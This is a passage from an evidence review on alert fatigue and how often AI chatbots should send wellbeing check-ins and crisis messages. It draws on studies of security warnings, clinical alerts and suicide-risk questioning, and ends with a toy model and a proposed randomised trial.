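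People can tire of even a few prompts a day. The students with the stand-up app got about four alarms a day, and the share they followed more than halved in eight weeks. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, sent questions four times a day to 82 people who had recently had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. The response rate fell from 91% on the first day to 68% on the twenty-first. But each set had up to 40 questions and took nearly three minutes to answer, so it took far more effort than a break reminder does.

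Even one extra message a week may matter. In Baseman and colleagues' trial of public health messages, the odds of remembering a message were 41% lower with one more message per week. If half of the recipients would otherwise have remembered it, that means about 37% would with the extra message. This may not be fatigue, since one message among several is harder to remember even if you read them all carefully.

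Other infrequent messages did no visible harm. The Drink Less notifications, at about four a week, kept most of their effect for a month. What people have to do in response to a message seems to matter as well as how often it comes, so the number of check-ins alone isn't enough to predict fatigue. Chatbot users will get far fewer check-ins than nurses get alarms, but possibly still enough to tire of them.

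### Will most check-ins be irrelevant, and does that reduce response?

Whether a check-in is irrelevant depends on what it is for. A message sent to every ChatGPT user to find people in crisis would be irrelevant to almost all of them. A notice that the chatbot is not human is irrelevant to nearly everyone because they already know. A break suggestion could help anyone who has lost track of time, but nobody seems to have measured how many recipients have.

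The claim that people respond less when alerts are irrelevant is less certain. False alarms usually reduced response in laboratories, but air traffic controllers kept responding when about half of their alerts were false. In the opinion piece *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, Irfan (2026) predicts that people will stop noticing labels on AI-generated content once the labels are everywhere. Irfan's best evidence is that many people accept cookie banners by habit on every site.

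Cookie banners are a good comparison for ChatGPT's break reminder, because both interrupt what people came to do and can be dismissed with one click. They are a worse comparison for a crisis message, which responds to something the user has just written and could matter a great deal if it is right. The comparison is therefore fairly reliable for timed notices but much less so for crisis messages, unless fatigue carries over from one to the other.

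### Does fatigue spread to the messages that matter?

Vance and colleagues tested carry-over with 600 people recruited online. Participants had ten seconds to decide whether each picture of Batman was a photograph or a cartoon, and believed that mistakes would reduce their bonus. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". For half of the participants, a security warning that appeared to come from a real website replaced the first score box. The other half got the warning after 14 score boxes.

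Each participant saw only one warning. The table shows the percentage who took the risky option, calculated from the odds in the paper. Each percentage is based on about 60 people.

| What the warning concerned | Looked like the score box? | Took the risk when the warning came first | Took the risk after 14 score boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the user's location | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| Installing a browser add-on | Yes | 25% | 39% |
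| Opening a spreadsheet that could run code | No | 13% | 8% |
| Saving a program | No | 3% | 3% |

People who had dismissed 14 harmless score boxes were nearly twice as likely to share their location, although they had never seen the location warning before. The two warnings that looked different did not become measurably less effective. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and they responded to it about as quickly after 14 score boxes as at the start. General tiredness should have changed their response to the duck too, so Vance and colleagues concluded that people had become habituated to the look of the box.

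The experiment gives weaker evidence about why the different-looking warnings stayed effective. They differed in content as well as appearance, and hardly anyone was willing to save an unknown program even at the start, so the obvious danger may have mattered more than the design of that warning. Showing the same warning in two designs would have been a better test. People also responded to the program warning about half a second faster after 14 score boxes. The paper treats this as no change, but the difference is statistically significant by its own figures (p = 0.021), so a different look may reduce carry-over without preventing it.

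The participants also saw all 14 boxes within minutes, whereas a chatbot user might take a week or more to see as many break reminders. Vance and colleagues note that habituation is typically short-lived, but some related changes in how the brain processes familiar images can last.

*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, strengthens the case. In two field experiments and one with brain scans, it again found that habituation to routine notifications carried over to security warnings. Changing either how the warning looked or how people had to respond to it reduced the effect. The paper also argues that carry-over can happen even when people can consciously tell the two kinds of message apart, so a user who could easily explain the difference between a break reminder and a crisis message might still dismiss both by reflex.

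Distrust of one automated aid can also spread to others. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) had people watch eight gauges, each with its own automated aid. One aid was right 70% of the time, and the other seven were always right. The unreliable aid reduced both compliance with the perfect ones and reliance on them, especially when its errors were false alarms. Giving check-ins a new colour or shape might not fix this, because a user who has decided that the company's software doesn't understand them could reject any message it sends.

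No experiment has tested whether people who learn to ignore break reminders also ignore crisis messages. The security experiments make this plausible if both appear in similar boxes. A helpline number in the chatbot's ordinary reply may be safer than one in a box, because users have a reason to keep reading the replies.

### What if the recipient is the person at risk?

A nurse who hears an alarm is trained, on duty and usually not the one in danger. A person who receives a crisis message from a chatbot may be unable to respond to it, even if they have never seen one before.

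For *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had left psychiatric hospitals after a suicide attempt or suicidal crisis. Their phones had asked about suicidal thoughts four times a day for about three weeks, then on two days a week for six months. Several thought they would not answer during a crisis, or had stopped answering in one. They described tunnel vision, feeling detached from reality and finding the questions annoying. One said that once the decision was made, it no longer mattered whether they answered.

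But another participant, who attempted suicide twice during the study, had told the app beforehand that he was highly suicidal. The researchers had warned participants that nobody would monitor their answers, whereas a chatbot could have replied at once. The participant also thought it unrealistic to expect someone in that state to start a survey themselves, which is an argument for sending check-ins instead of waiting for people to ask for help.

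Failing to answer a check-in can itself be a warning sign. In *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking*, Wang, Coppersmith and colleagues (2021) asked 83 psychiatric inpatients about suicidal thoughts several times a day. Nine of them attempted suicide in the month after they left hospital. The researchers first predicted these attempts from patients' average answers, then added the share of prompts each patient had missed. This improved the prediction from 0.81 to 0.93, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Missed prompts were the most important predictor in the combined model.

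The result is based on only nine attempts and could easily change in a larger study. Kivelä and colleagues found that people with more severe suicidal thoughts at the start missed no more prompts than the others. People also miss prompts because they have lost a phone or started a new job. Still, an ignored check-in may be evidence about the user, whereas a hospital would not normally treat a nurse's failure to respond to an alarm as evidence about the patient. A chatbot company that blamed every ignored check-in on fatigue might therefore overlook the users in most danger.

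### What can a question do that an alarm can't?

A heart monitor has already taken a measurement when it sounds an alarm, whereas a chatbot checks in by asking a question. The answer may reveal something the chatbot could not have inferred from the conversation, but it depends partly on how the question is worded.

*Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* examined how emergency department staff asked patients about self-harm. Patients disclosed it in 8% of cases when the wording invited a "no", as in "No thoughts of harming yourself?", and in 65% when it invited a "yes". Part of this gap may arise because staff choose wording that invites a "yes" for patients they already worry about. Even so, a check-in that asks "Everything okay?" above a large "I'm fine" button seems designed to get a reassuring answer.

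Check-in questions can also miss periods of distress because of when they are asked. Harvard Gazette's *Tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* (2023) reports a study in which periods of elevated suicidal desire seemed to last 9.5 hours on average when researchers asked less often, but 1.4 hours when they asked very frequently. If a period started at a random time and lasted 1.4 hours, a question asked every three hours would fall within it less than half the time, and a daily question about 6% of the time. A chatbot may do better because some people open it when they feel worst.

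A chatbot can also change its questions and remember the answers. Participants in Spangenberg and colleagues' study wanted new questions from time to time, and complained that the fixed ones no longer suited them as they recovered. A chatbot could in principle fix both problems, although the assistant that Min and colleagues simulated often failed to use what it remembered.

Some participants valued the questions for their own sake, as hospital staff rarely value alarms. One, who had no therapist at the time, called the app a kind of everyday companion and felt less alone knowing that people had made it. Users like this might welcome more check-ins for a while, although other participants found them increasingly burdensome as their health improved.

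### Does asking about suicide cause harm?

If asking about suicide made people more suicidal, frequent questions would be dangerous even to people who never tired of them. Research on single or occasional questions is reassuring. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) combined 13 articles and found no significant harm. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies and found slightly less suicidal thinking (by 0.13 standard deviations) and less suicidal behaviour afterwards.

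The evidence that asking helps is weaker than the evidence that it does no harm. People often join studies when they feel bad and would have improved anyway. In *What's the harm in asking?*, Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues used a better test, pooling eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who weren't. They found no significant effect in either direction and called for more high-quality trials before anyone draws a firm conclusion.

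Repeated questions are a closer match for chatbot check-ins than hospital alarms are. Kivelä and colleagues found no average rise in suicidal thoughts or negative mood over three weeks. But of the 58 people who gave feedback, 22% said the questions had worsened their mood, 22% said they had improved it, and 18% said they had triggered suicidal thoughts. People with post-traumatic stress disorder were among the most likely to say the questions had triggered such thoughts. In a study by Spangenberg and colleagues, some participants also had suicidal thoughts for a few hours after a prompt, but none said the prompts had led to suicidal actions. Such brief effects could go undetected in an average.

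These studies took precautions that a chatbot company usually doesn't. Before Kivelä and colleagues sent any questions, they:

- interviewed each participant and obtained written consent
- excluded people with bipolar disorder, psychotic disorders or severe substance dependence
- wrote a personal safety plan with each participant
- informed the participant's doctor.

They also phoned anyone who hadn't answered any questions for 72 hours. A company's chatbot may ask users the question without warning. The research makes it unlikely that a plain question gives someone the idea of suicide, but it can't rule out harm from repeatedly asking people nobody has screened or prepared.

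A question that is safe to ask does not necessarily help. Smith (2023), in *Does Suicide Risk Screening…Actually Reduce Suicide?*, summarises a review that found no reduction in suicidal thoughts or attempts from screening, though the evidence was very limited. Follow-up after a known attempt looks more promising. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* pooled 23 comparisons and found that the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with follow-up. Adjusting for studies that may have gone unpublished shrank the reduction to 16%, which was not statistically significant, but that adjustment is unreliable when studies differ as much as these did. The people in these trials had all attempted suicide, so the result supports following up a crisis more than asking every user how they are.

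### Is it fatigue or something else?

People may dismiss a check-in because they resent it. Indiana University's *Fear as a complex emotion* (2025) describes research on phone security notifications in which people who felt more irritation than fear tended to reject the advice. Some showed reactance, resisting the message because it felt like pressure. A crisis message could provoke this the first time it appears, particularly if it interrupts someone who wanted to be heard.

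Others may be hiding how they feel. One participant in Spangenberg and colleagues' study never told anyone about his suicidal thoughts because anyone he told would have tried to stop him. Mad in America's *Meta-Analysis Finds Asking About Suicidal Thoughts Does Not Predict Suicide* reports that, across 70 studies, about 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when asked. Some may have answered truthfully, since suicidal thoughts come and go, but others presumably hid them out of shame or fear of the consequences.

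Kivelä and colleagues warn that people may under-report suicidal thoughts, or stop answering, if they expect researchers to intervene. The same could happen with chatbots that alert parents or emergency contacts. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she told nobody else, and might not have if she had expected it to tell her family. If answers to a check-in have greater consequences, fewer people may answer honestly, which would make the check-in less useful.

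The table lists patterns that might help a company tell these explanations apart. The patterns are predictions, and more than one explanation may apply to the same person.

| Reason for dismissing a check-in | Likely pattern | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Response weakens as messages accumulate | Fewer or more accurate messages |
| Resentment | Rejection may start with the first message and vary with its tone | Less pressure and better timing |
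| Shame or concealment | The user says they are fine, especially if an answer could alert someone | Privacy and a clear account of what happens next |
| A crisis | Someone who usually answers suddenly stops | Contact from another person |
| The user really is fine | Dismissals stay common, but people accept help when they need it | Better targeting, or no change |

A user's response to their first check-in is useful but inconclusive evidence of whether fatigue causes dismissals. Someone who dismisses it can't yet be tired of that chatbot's check-ins, but they may have spent years dismissing pop-ups that look just like it.

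## How often should a chatbot check in, and with whom?

The best frequency depends on how much attention each unwanted message uses up. Nobody has measured this for chatbots, but a simple model shows how much it matters.

### A model of the trade-off

Suppose a chatbot checks in with a user on a fixed schedule. The user has a 50% chance of reading the first check-in, and each irrelevant one lowers the chance of reading the next by a fixed proportion. After 90 days, the user has a crisis that lasts three days. These numbers are illustrative.

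Suppose a user starts with a 50% chance of reading a check-in, each check-in lowers that chance by 2%, and a three-day crisis begins after 90 days. With daily check-ins, the chance of reading any one of them has fallen to 8% by then (0.5 × 0.98^90). Three arrive during the crisis, so the chance of reading at least one is about 22%. With weekly check-ins, the user has received only 13 and still has a 38% chance of reading the next. But a weekly check-in has only a three-in-seven chance of arriving during the crisis, so the chance that the user reads one in that time is 16%.

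The table shows the chance of reading at least one check-in during the crisis for different schedules and losses.

| Schedule | Irrelevant check-ins before the crisis | No loss | 2% loss per message | 5% loss | 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 90 | 88% | 22% | 1.5% | Under 0.1% |
| Every three days | 30 | 50% | 27% | 11% | 2% |
| Weekly | 13 | 21% | 16% | 11% | 5% |
| Every 30 days | 3 | 5% | 5% | 4% | 4% |

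Daily check-ins work better than weekly ones only if each message reduces attention by less than about 2.4%. When check-ins are at least three days apart, the best number to send before the crisis is roughly one divided by this loss. At a 5% loss, that is about 20 messages in 90 days, or one every four or five days. Sending more makes it more likely that one arrives during the crisis, but the lost attention outweighs that benefit.

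The daily figures assume that a person's chance of reading one check-in doesn't depend on whether they read the others. That may be wrong, since someone who is too distressed to read Monday's check-in may be just as distressed on Tuesday. If a person who ignores the first check-in of the crisis always ignores the other two, the daily figure at a 2% loss falls from 22% to 8%, and weekly check-ins become the better choice. The model also assumes that attention never recovers between messages. If it does, longer gaps would look better than they do here.

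Earlier trials don't narrow down the loss enough to choose a schedule. Students' compliance with stand-up alarms fell by a little under 0.5% per alarm, while the effect of the HeartSteps suggestions fell by nearly 3% per suggestion. These figures fall on opposite sides of 2.4%, though they measure different things and neither measures reading.

### The case for interrupting rarely

Triggered check-ins avoid much of this trade-off because users get fewer irrelevant messages. If a detector caught 60% of crises and never raised a false alarm, the user in the model would have a 30% chance of reading a check-in during the crisis. That is better than any schedule in the table once the loss per message is 2% or more. Even with a 5% loss per message, two earlier false alarms would lower the chance only to 27%.

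*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of alert on clinicians at neurology clinics in Tennessee. Some neurological conditions raise the risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics routinely screened for it. When a patient arrived, a statistical model used their medical records to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was at least 2%, the software randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up they had to deal with or a line in the patient's summary panel that read "elevated suicide risk score". Hovering over the line opened the same pop-up.

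Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%), but in 12 of 307 visits with the quiet alert (4%). The software alerted clinicians in 8% of the 7,732 visits during the trial.

Clinicians who decided to assess a patient did not always record an assessment. They documented an assessment in 63 of the pop-up visits (22%) and 11 of the quiet-alert visits (4%). In the previous year, they had documented one for 8% of patients with similar predicted risk. The pop-up seems to have helped, though less than one would expect from the 42%, while the quiet alert did no better than no alert.

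This is good evidence that an interruption gets more attention than a notice left in the corner of a screen. The evidence for keeping interruptions rare is less direct. The trial involved 71 clinicians, so each got about four of these pop-ups in six months, hardly enough to tire of them. No group got frequent pop-ups for comparison, and Walsh and colleagues don't report whether the response weakened over time.

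The trial also shows that an alert can be uncertain even when there are good grounds for it. The model's estimates implied about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients in the month after their visits. The medical records showed none, although they might not include attempts treated elsewhere. The trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevented suicide. A 3% risk still seems high enough to justify a conversation.

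### Do graded alerts get a better response?

Software can interrupt more forcefully when the danger is greater. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American medical centres that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One displayed its alerts differently according to severity, and the other didn't. Prescribers followed 29% of alerts at the first centre and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%.

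The graded centre used "hard stops" for its most severe alerts, which are meant to block the order, so the 100% is less impressive. The moderately severe alerts are more informative, since prescribers heeded 29% of them at the graded centre and 10% at the other. But the centres may have differed in other ways, and prescribers weren't randomly assigned to them.

A much larger study from Shanghai suggests that how people respond to an alert depends on what it requires them to do. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed 123,914 flagged prescriptions at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital. Doctors could ignore the lowest level of alert, and only 1% of those alerts stopped the prescription. At the middle level, doctors had to change the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it,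 and 54% of alerts stopped it. At the top level, they had to change it, and 97% of alerts stopped it. The levels also covered different problems, so the extra effort may not explain the whole difference.

A chatbot can't force someone to call a helpline, and making a distressed person justify a refusal could easily feel like punishment. The chatbot could reasonably ask for a little more than a click when someone has described a plan to kill themselves, and for no response when it suggests a break.

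At the Shanghai hospital, thousands of additional useful alerts don't seem to have reduced doctors' attention to the rest, at least at first. In April 2024, the hospital's pharmacists corrected a rule about the dose of a children's nasal spray, which raised alerts about it from a handful a month to about 3,000 in May. Doctors heeded about 85% of the nasal spray alerts over the year. If they heeded the same share in May, they heeded about 24% of all the other alerts that month, compared with 22% of alerts in March.

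Labelling an alert as severe does not ensure that people will heed it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites a study by Edrees and colleagues in which clinicians overrode 87.3% of alerts in the highest severity category. More than half of the alerts concerned the same anti-nausea drug combined with drugs that affect heart rhythm. People would probably also dismiss a chatbot's most urgent message if it appeared at every mention of death.

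### Which designs have evidence behind them?

A cap on messages is the simplest remedy for fatigue, but the best test of it had disappointing results. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a Baltimore hospital that switched off a class of alerts. The share of drug orders that produced an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but the share of those orders that prescribers cancelled in response rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. The hospital had hoped staff would pay more attention to its other alerts, but when an alert appeared alone, they accepted 7.7% of warnings about duplicate drugs both before and after the change, and their acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

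The remaining alerts were probably still too poor to get much attention. Duplicate warnings appeared even for drugs that staff commonly reordered within a day, and several kinds of alert used the same window, font and colour. Clinicians responded better at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened out many unimportant alerts. According to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, they accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts, though there was no comparison group. A chatbot company should probably still cap its break suggestions to save users time, but it shouldn't expect a cap alone to make them read crisis messages.

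A chatbot has more reason to stay silent after a dismissal when its next message would be the same. The clinicians in Ancker's study overrode nearly nine in ten repeats of a reminder they had already overridden, so sending it again achieved little. Users also notice when a chatbot keeps raising a subject. *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of a chatbot that checked in each morning and evening, lists repeating prompts and overlooking users' resistance among the chatbot's problems.

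But one dismissal is weak evidence that a person will never want help. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts, who received six surveys a day on their phones for two weeks. If someone reported more than minimal intent to kill themselves, an automated tool called ResourceBot asked, at most once a day, whether they were having a hard time. Of the 35 people who opened it, 19 skipped that question the first time. On later occasions, people skipped it only 24% of the time. The 24% figure gives more weight to people who used the tool often, so it doesn't prove that anyone became more willing to answer. Still, if the tool had permanently stopped asking after the first skipped question, it would have cut off more than half of these people.

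A sensible compromise is to pause one kind of check-in for a week or two after a user dismisses it, while leaving crisis messages on. Similarly, in the Tennessee trial, an icon stayed on the patient's record after a clinician dismissed the pop-up.

### Asking before referring

A chatbot can also respond to a detector's flag with a gentle question instead of an immediate crisis message. Most crisis flags on a general chatbot would be wrong, and the user's answer helps correct those mistakes. In hospitals, pharmacists can screen alerts in a similar way. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* describes pharmacists who checked computer alerts before contacting doctors. They acted on only 38% of the technically valid critical alerts, and doctors accepted 71% of the resulting recommendations. That is far above the usual response to automated alerts, though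 a colleague's recommendation is also harder to dismiss than a pop-up.

Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform*, studied the approach on Koko, an anonymous peer support app. Classifiers, and human moderators in uncertain cases, flagged posts by 1,580 users as possible crises. A bot immediately asked those users what was troubling them and let them say that it had misunderstood. About 66% confirmed they were in crisis. The rest split almost evenly between those who said they weren't and those who said they were writing about someone else.

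Some of those denials were probably untrue. In a follow-up survey, 41% of respondents who had denied being in crisis said they had used crisis services, as did 48% of those who had said the post was about someone else. The app had shown people a list of crisis services whatever their answer, which seems wise. A company that treated every denial as a false alarm would underestimate its detector's accuracy and withdraw help from some people who needed it.

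Koko then asked a random half of the users how likely they were to use the services. If they seemed reluctant, it asked what was stopping them and briefly addressed the concern. For example, it told people who feared a visit from the police that this happens in fewer than 1% of calls. Among users who answered the follow-up survey, this step was associated with a 23% increase in the use of crisis services. However, only 41% answered, and one of the researchers co-founded Koko.

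ResourceBot used much the same approach and had no such success. People opened it and responded 87% of the time, and in 122 of 192 responses they confirmed that they were having a hard time. But in 165 follow-up surveys, nobody reported using a crisis service afterwards. The most common reason for not using one was that they didn't think it would help. Participants who had called a crisis line before the study rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average.

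People kept opening the tool and answering it but didn't want what it offered, so fatigue can't easily explain this result. Coppersmith and colleagues suggest adding coping skills, such as relaxation or distraction. Helplines have trouble reaching even people who come to them first. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month complete a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch helpline's website. About 70% score high for severity, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

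Contact from a person may work better. In *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings*, Graupensperger, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2025) found that among people whose screening showed suicide risk, those staff reached were 30% less likely to have suicidal thoughts again. The people staff reached may already have been doing better, and all the researchers worked for the company that ran the service. But a gentle question followed by an offer of human contact deserves a proper test.

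### Letting the user or the moment decide

The evidence is weaker for letting users choose their own schedules. The chatbot in *Having Lunch Now* let people set the hour of its morning and evening check-ins. In *Digital Prompts to Increase Engagement With the Headspace App*, parents picked a three-hour window for prompts to practise mindfulness and could change it at any time. Neither study compared chosen times with imposed ones, so we don't know whether choosing the times slows fatigue.

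Letting users control check-ins also has risks. Coleman and colleagues warn that letting busy prescribers switch alerts on and off could introduce mistakes. A chatbot user might turn off all check-ins on a good day and forget to turn them back on when things get worse. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) recommends letting users lead while keeping the ability to step in when safety is at stake. For chatbots, this could mean letting users schedule or switch off ordinary check-ins but not crisis messages.

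Prompts tied to events, such as use of the chatbot at 3 am, are plausible but almost untested. *Notifications to Improve Engagement With an Alcohol Reduction App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2020) explains that Drink Less moved its daily reminder from 11 am to the evening, when users might be more likely both to drink too much and to open the app. The later trial sent every notification at 8 pm, so it can't show whether the move helped. Late-night use is also hard to interpret, because it might mean insomnia and despair, or a night shift, a new baby or an essay due in the morning. A change from someone's usual hours would be a better trigger than the hour itself, although the chatbot would have to track their habits.

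A distinct look for crisis messages has some of the best support, because in the security experiments habituation to routine notifications carried over less to warnings that looked different. It is also cheap and requires no data about the user. ResourceBot's designers gave it its own character and pictures, partly to set it apart from the surveys. They didn't compare it with a plain version, but people kept opening it. The look will stay distinct only if the company reserves it for crises.

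### What targeting can't do

Even if detectors send fewer and more relevant check-ins, timed ones may still be useful, because a detector can work only with what people reveal. Min and colleagues note that many people who seek emotional support from a chatbot start with everyday tasks and disclose sensitive concerns only once they trust it. In the model, even a perfect detector would reach none of the people who stay silent, while a weekly question would reach between 11% and 16% of them at a loss of 2% to 5% per message.

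Classifiers may miss even people who write about a crisis. Koko's classifiers correctly flagged 64% of crisis posts in testing, although the app's purpose is to collect posts about stressful situations.

Targeting also reduces users' privacy, because a detector has to analyse everybody's conversations to find a few people in distress. If a company stored its detector's flags, a leak or a court order could expose a list of people it had labelled as possibly suicidal, most of them wrongly. The mental health experts whom Dongre and colleagues interviewed wanted users to be able to delete detected stress events and sensitive conversations. They also worried that continuous sensing would feel intrusive if it led to frequent prompts.

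Monitoring may also lead people to hide their feelings. Coppersmith and colleagues looked for this and found no decline in reported suicidal intent over the two weeks. But their participants were anonymous and knew that no researcher was watching their answers, so the result is weak evidence that people would stay candid if a company planned to alert a parent or an emergency contact.

Unlike a detector, a timed question requires no surveillance and treats everyone alike, but most people won't need it. Combining a detector with an occasional timed question therefore seems better than using either alone. The chatbot should make the question easy to skip and explain who will see the answer.

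### How the legal intervals compare

The intervals in current laws don't depend on how users respond. New York's opening notice can appear every day, like the daily schedule in the model. A teenager in Washington who chatted for four hours every day would get about 360 hourly notices in 90 days. If each notice cut the chance of reading the next by 2%, that chance would end up well under 0.1%. The model probably overstates the decline at that extreme, since the physicians who got clinical trial alerts were still answering about a third of them after 36 weeks.

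The main danger is that users who get used to dismissing routine notices may dismiss crisis messages too. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting the interval lengthen after a user has dismissed several notices, or by setting a maximum frequency as well as a minimum. They could also require companies to make crisis messages look different from routine notices, which existing laws already allow.

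The crisis provisions fit the evidence better, particularly Oregon's rule on what to do when the first referral fails. But none of the state laws requires a company to find out whether people act on its crisis messages.

### A trial that could settle the question

A large chatbot company could answer most of these questions with a micro-randomised trial. It would first randomly assign consenting adults to one of four arms for 90 days.

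| Arm | Timed check-ins | Triggered check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis messages only | None | None |
| Weekly | One question a week about how the user is | None |
| Daily | One question a day about how the user is | None |
| Targeted | None | A gentle question when a detector finds signs of distress, at most once a day, with a week's pause after a dismissal |

Users in every arm would still get crisis messages, because withholding them would be unethical. Half the users in each arm would see these messages in the same kind of box as the check-ins, and the other half would see them in a distinct design.

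In the weekly and daily arms, the software would also withhold check-ins during randomly chosen weeks. Comparing weeks with and without check-ins would measure their effect, and comparing the arms would show how that effect changes with frequency. NeCamp and colleagues randomised by week because they expected their messages to change interns' behaviour over days rather than hours. Bell and colleagues also combined parallel arms with nightly randomisation.

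The main outcome should be whether people in a crisis act on the crisis message. They might open a helpline link, contact someone they trust, or report the next day that they had sought help. Trained reviewers would confirm which crises were real, without knowing which arm the person was in. Coleman and colleagues point out that outcomes such as death are too rare to show reliably what alerts achieve, while more common outcomes are less obviously relevant. Seeking help is a reasonable compromise, provided the researchers also track deaths and suicide attempts as far as they can.

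The second outcome would be the loss per message, measured by how quickly the response rate to the timed questions falls. Researchers could use this number in the model in place of the invented 2% and 5%. They should also record how many people turn check-ins off, stop using the chatbot or become less willing to mention suicidal thoughts. Mood is harder to measure, because a survey that asks everyone how they feel is itself a check-in. Surveying a small random sample once, at the end, would avoid most of that problem.

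The trial would have to be large because crises are rare. Suppose that in the arm without check-ins, 40% of people in crisis act on the message. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30% in another arm, researchers would need about 360 people with confirmed crises in each arm. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users have a crisis conversation in a given week. At most about 2% would therefore have one in 90 days, so each arm would need at least 18,000 people. All four arms together would involve fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

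The most useful comparison would be between the daily arm and the arm with no check-ins. If people in both respond to crisis messages equally often, frequent check-ins may be annoying but are probably not dangerous. If people in the daily arm respond less often, and the distinct design doesn't close the gap, lawmakers would have good reason to reconsider requiring such frequent notices.
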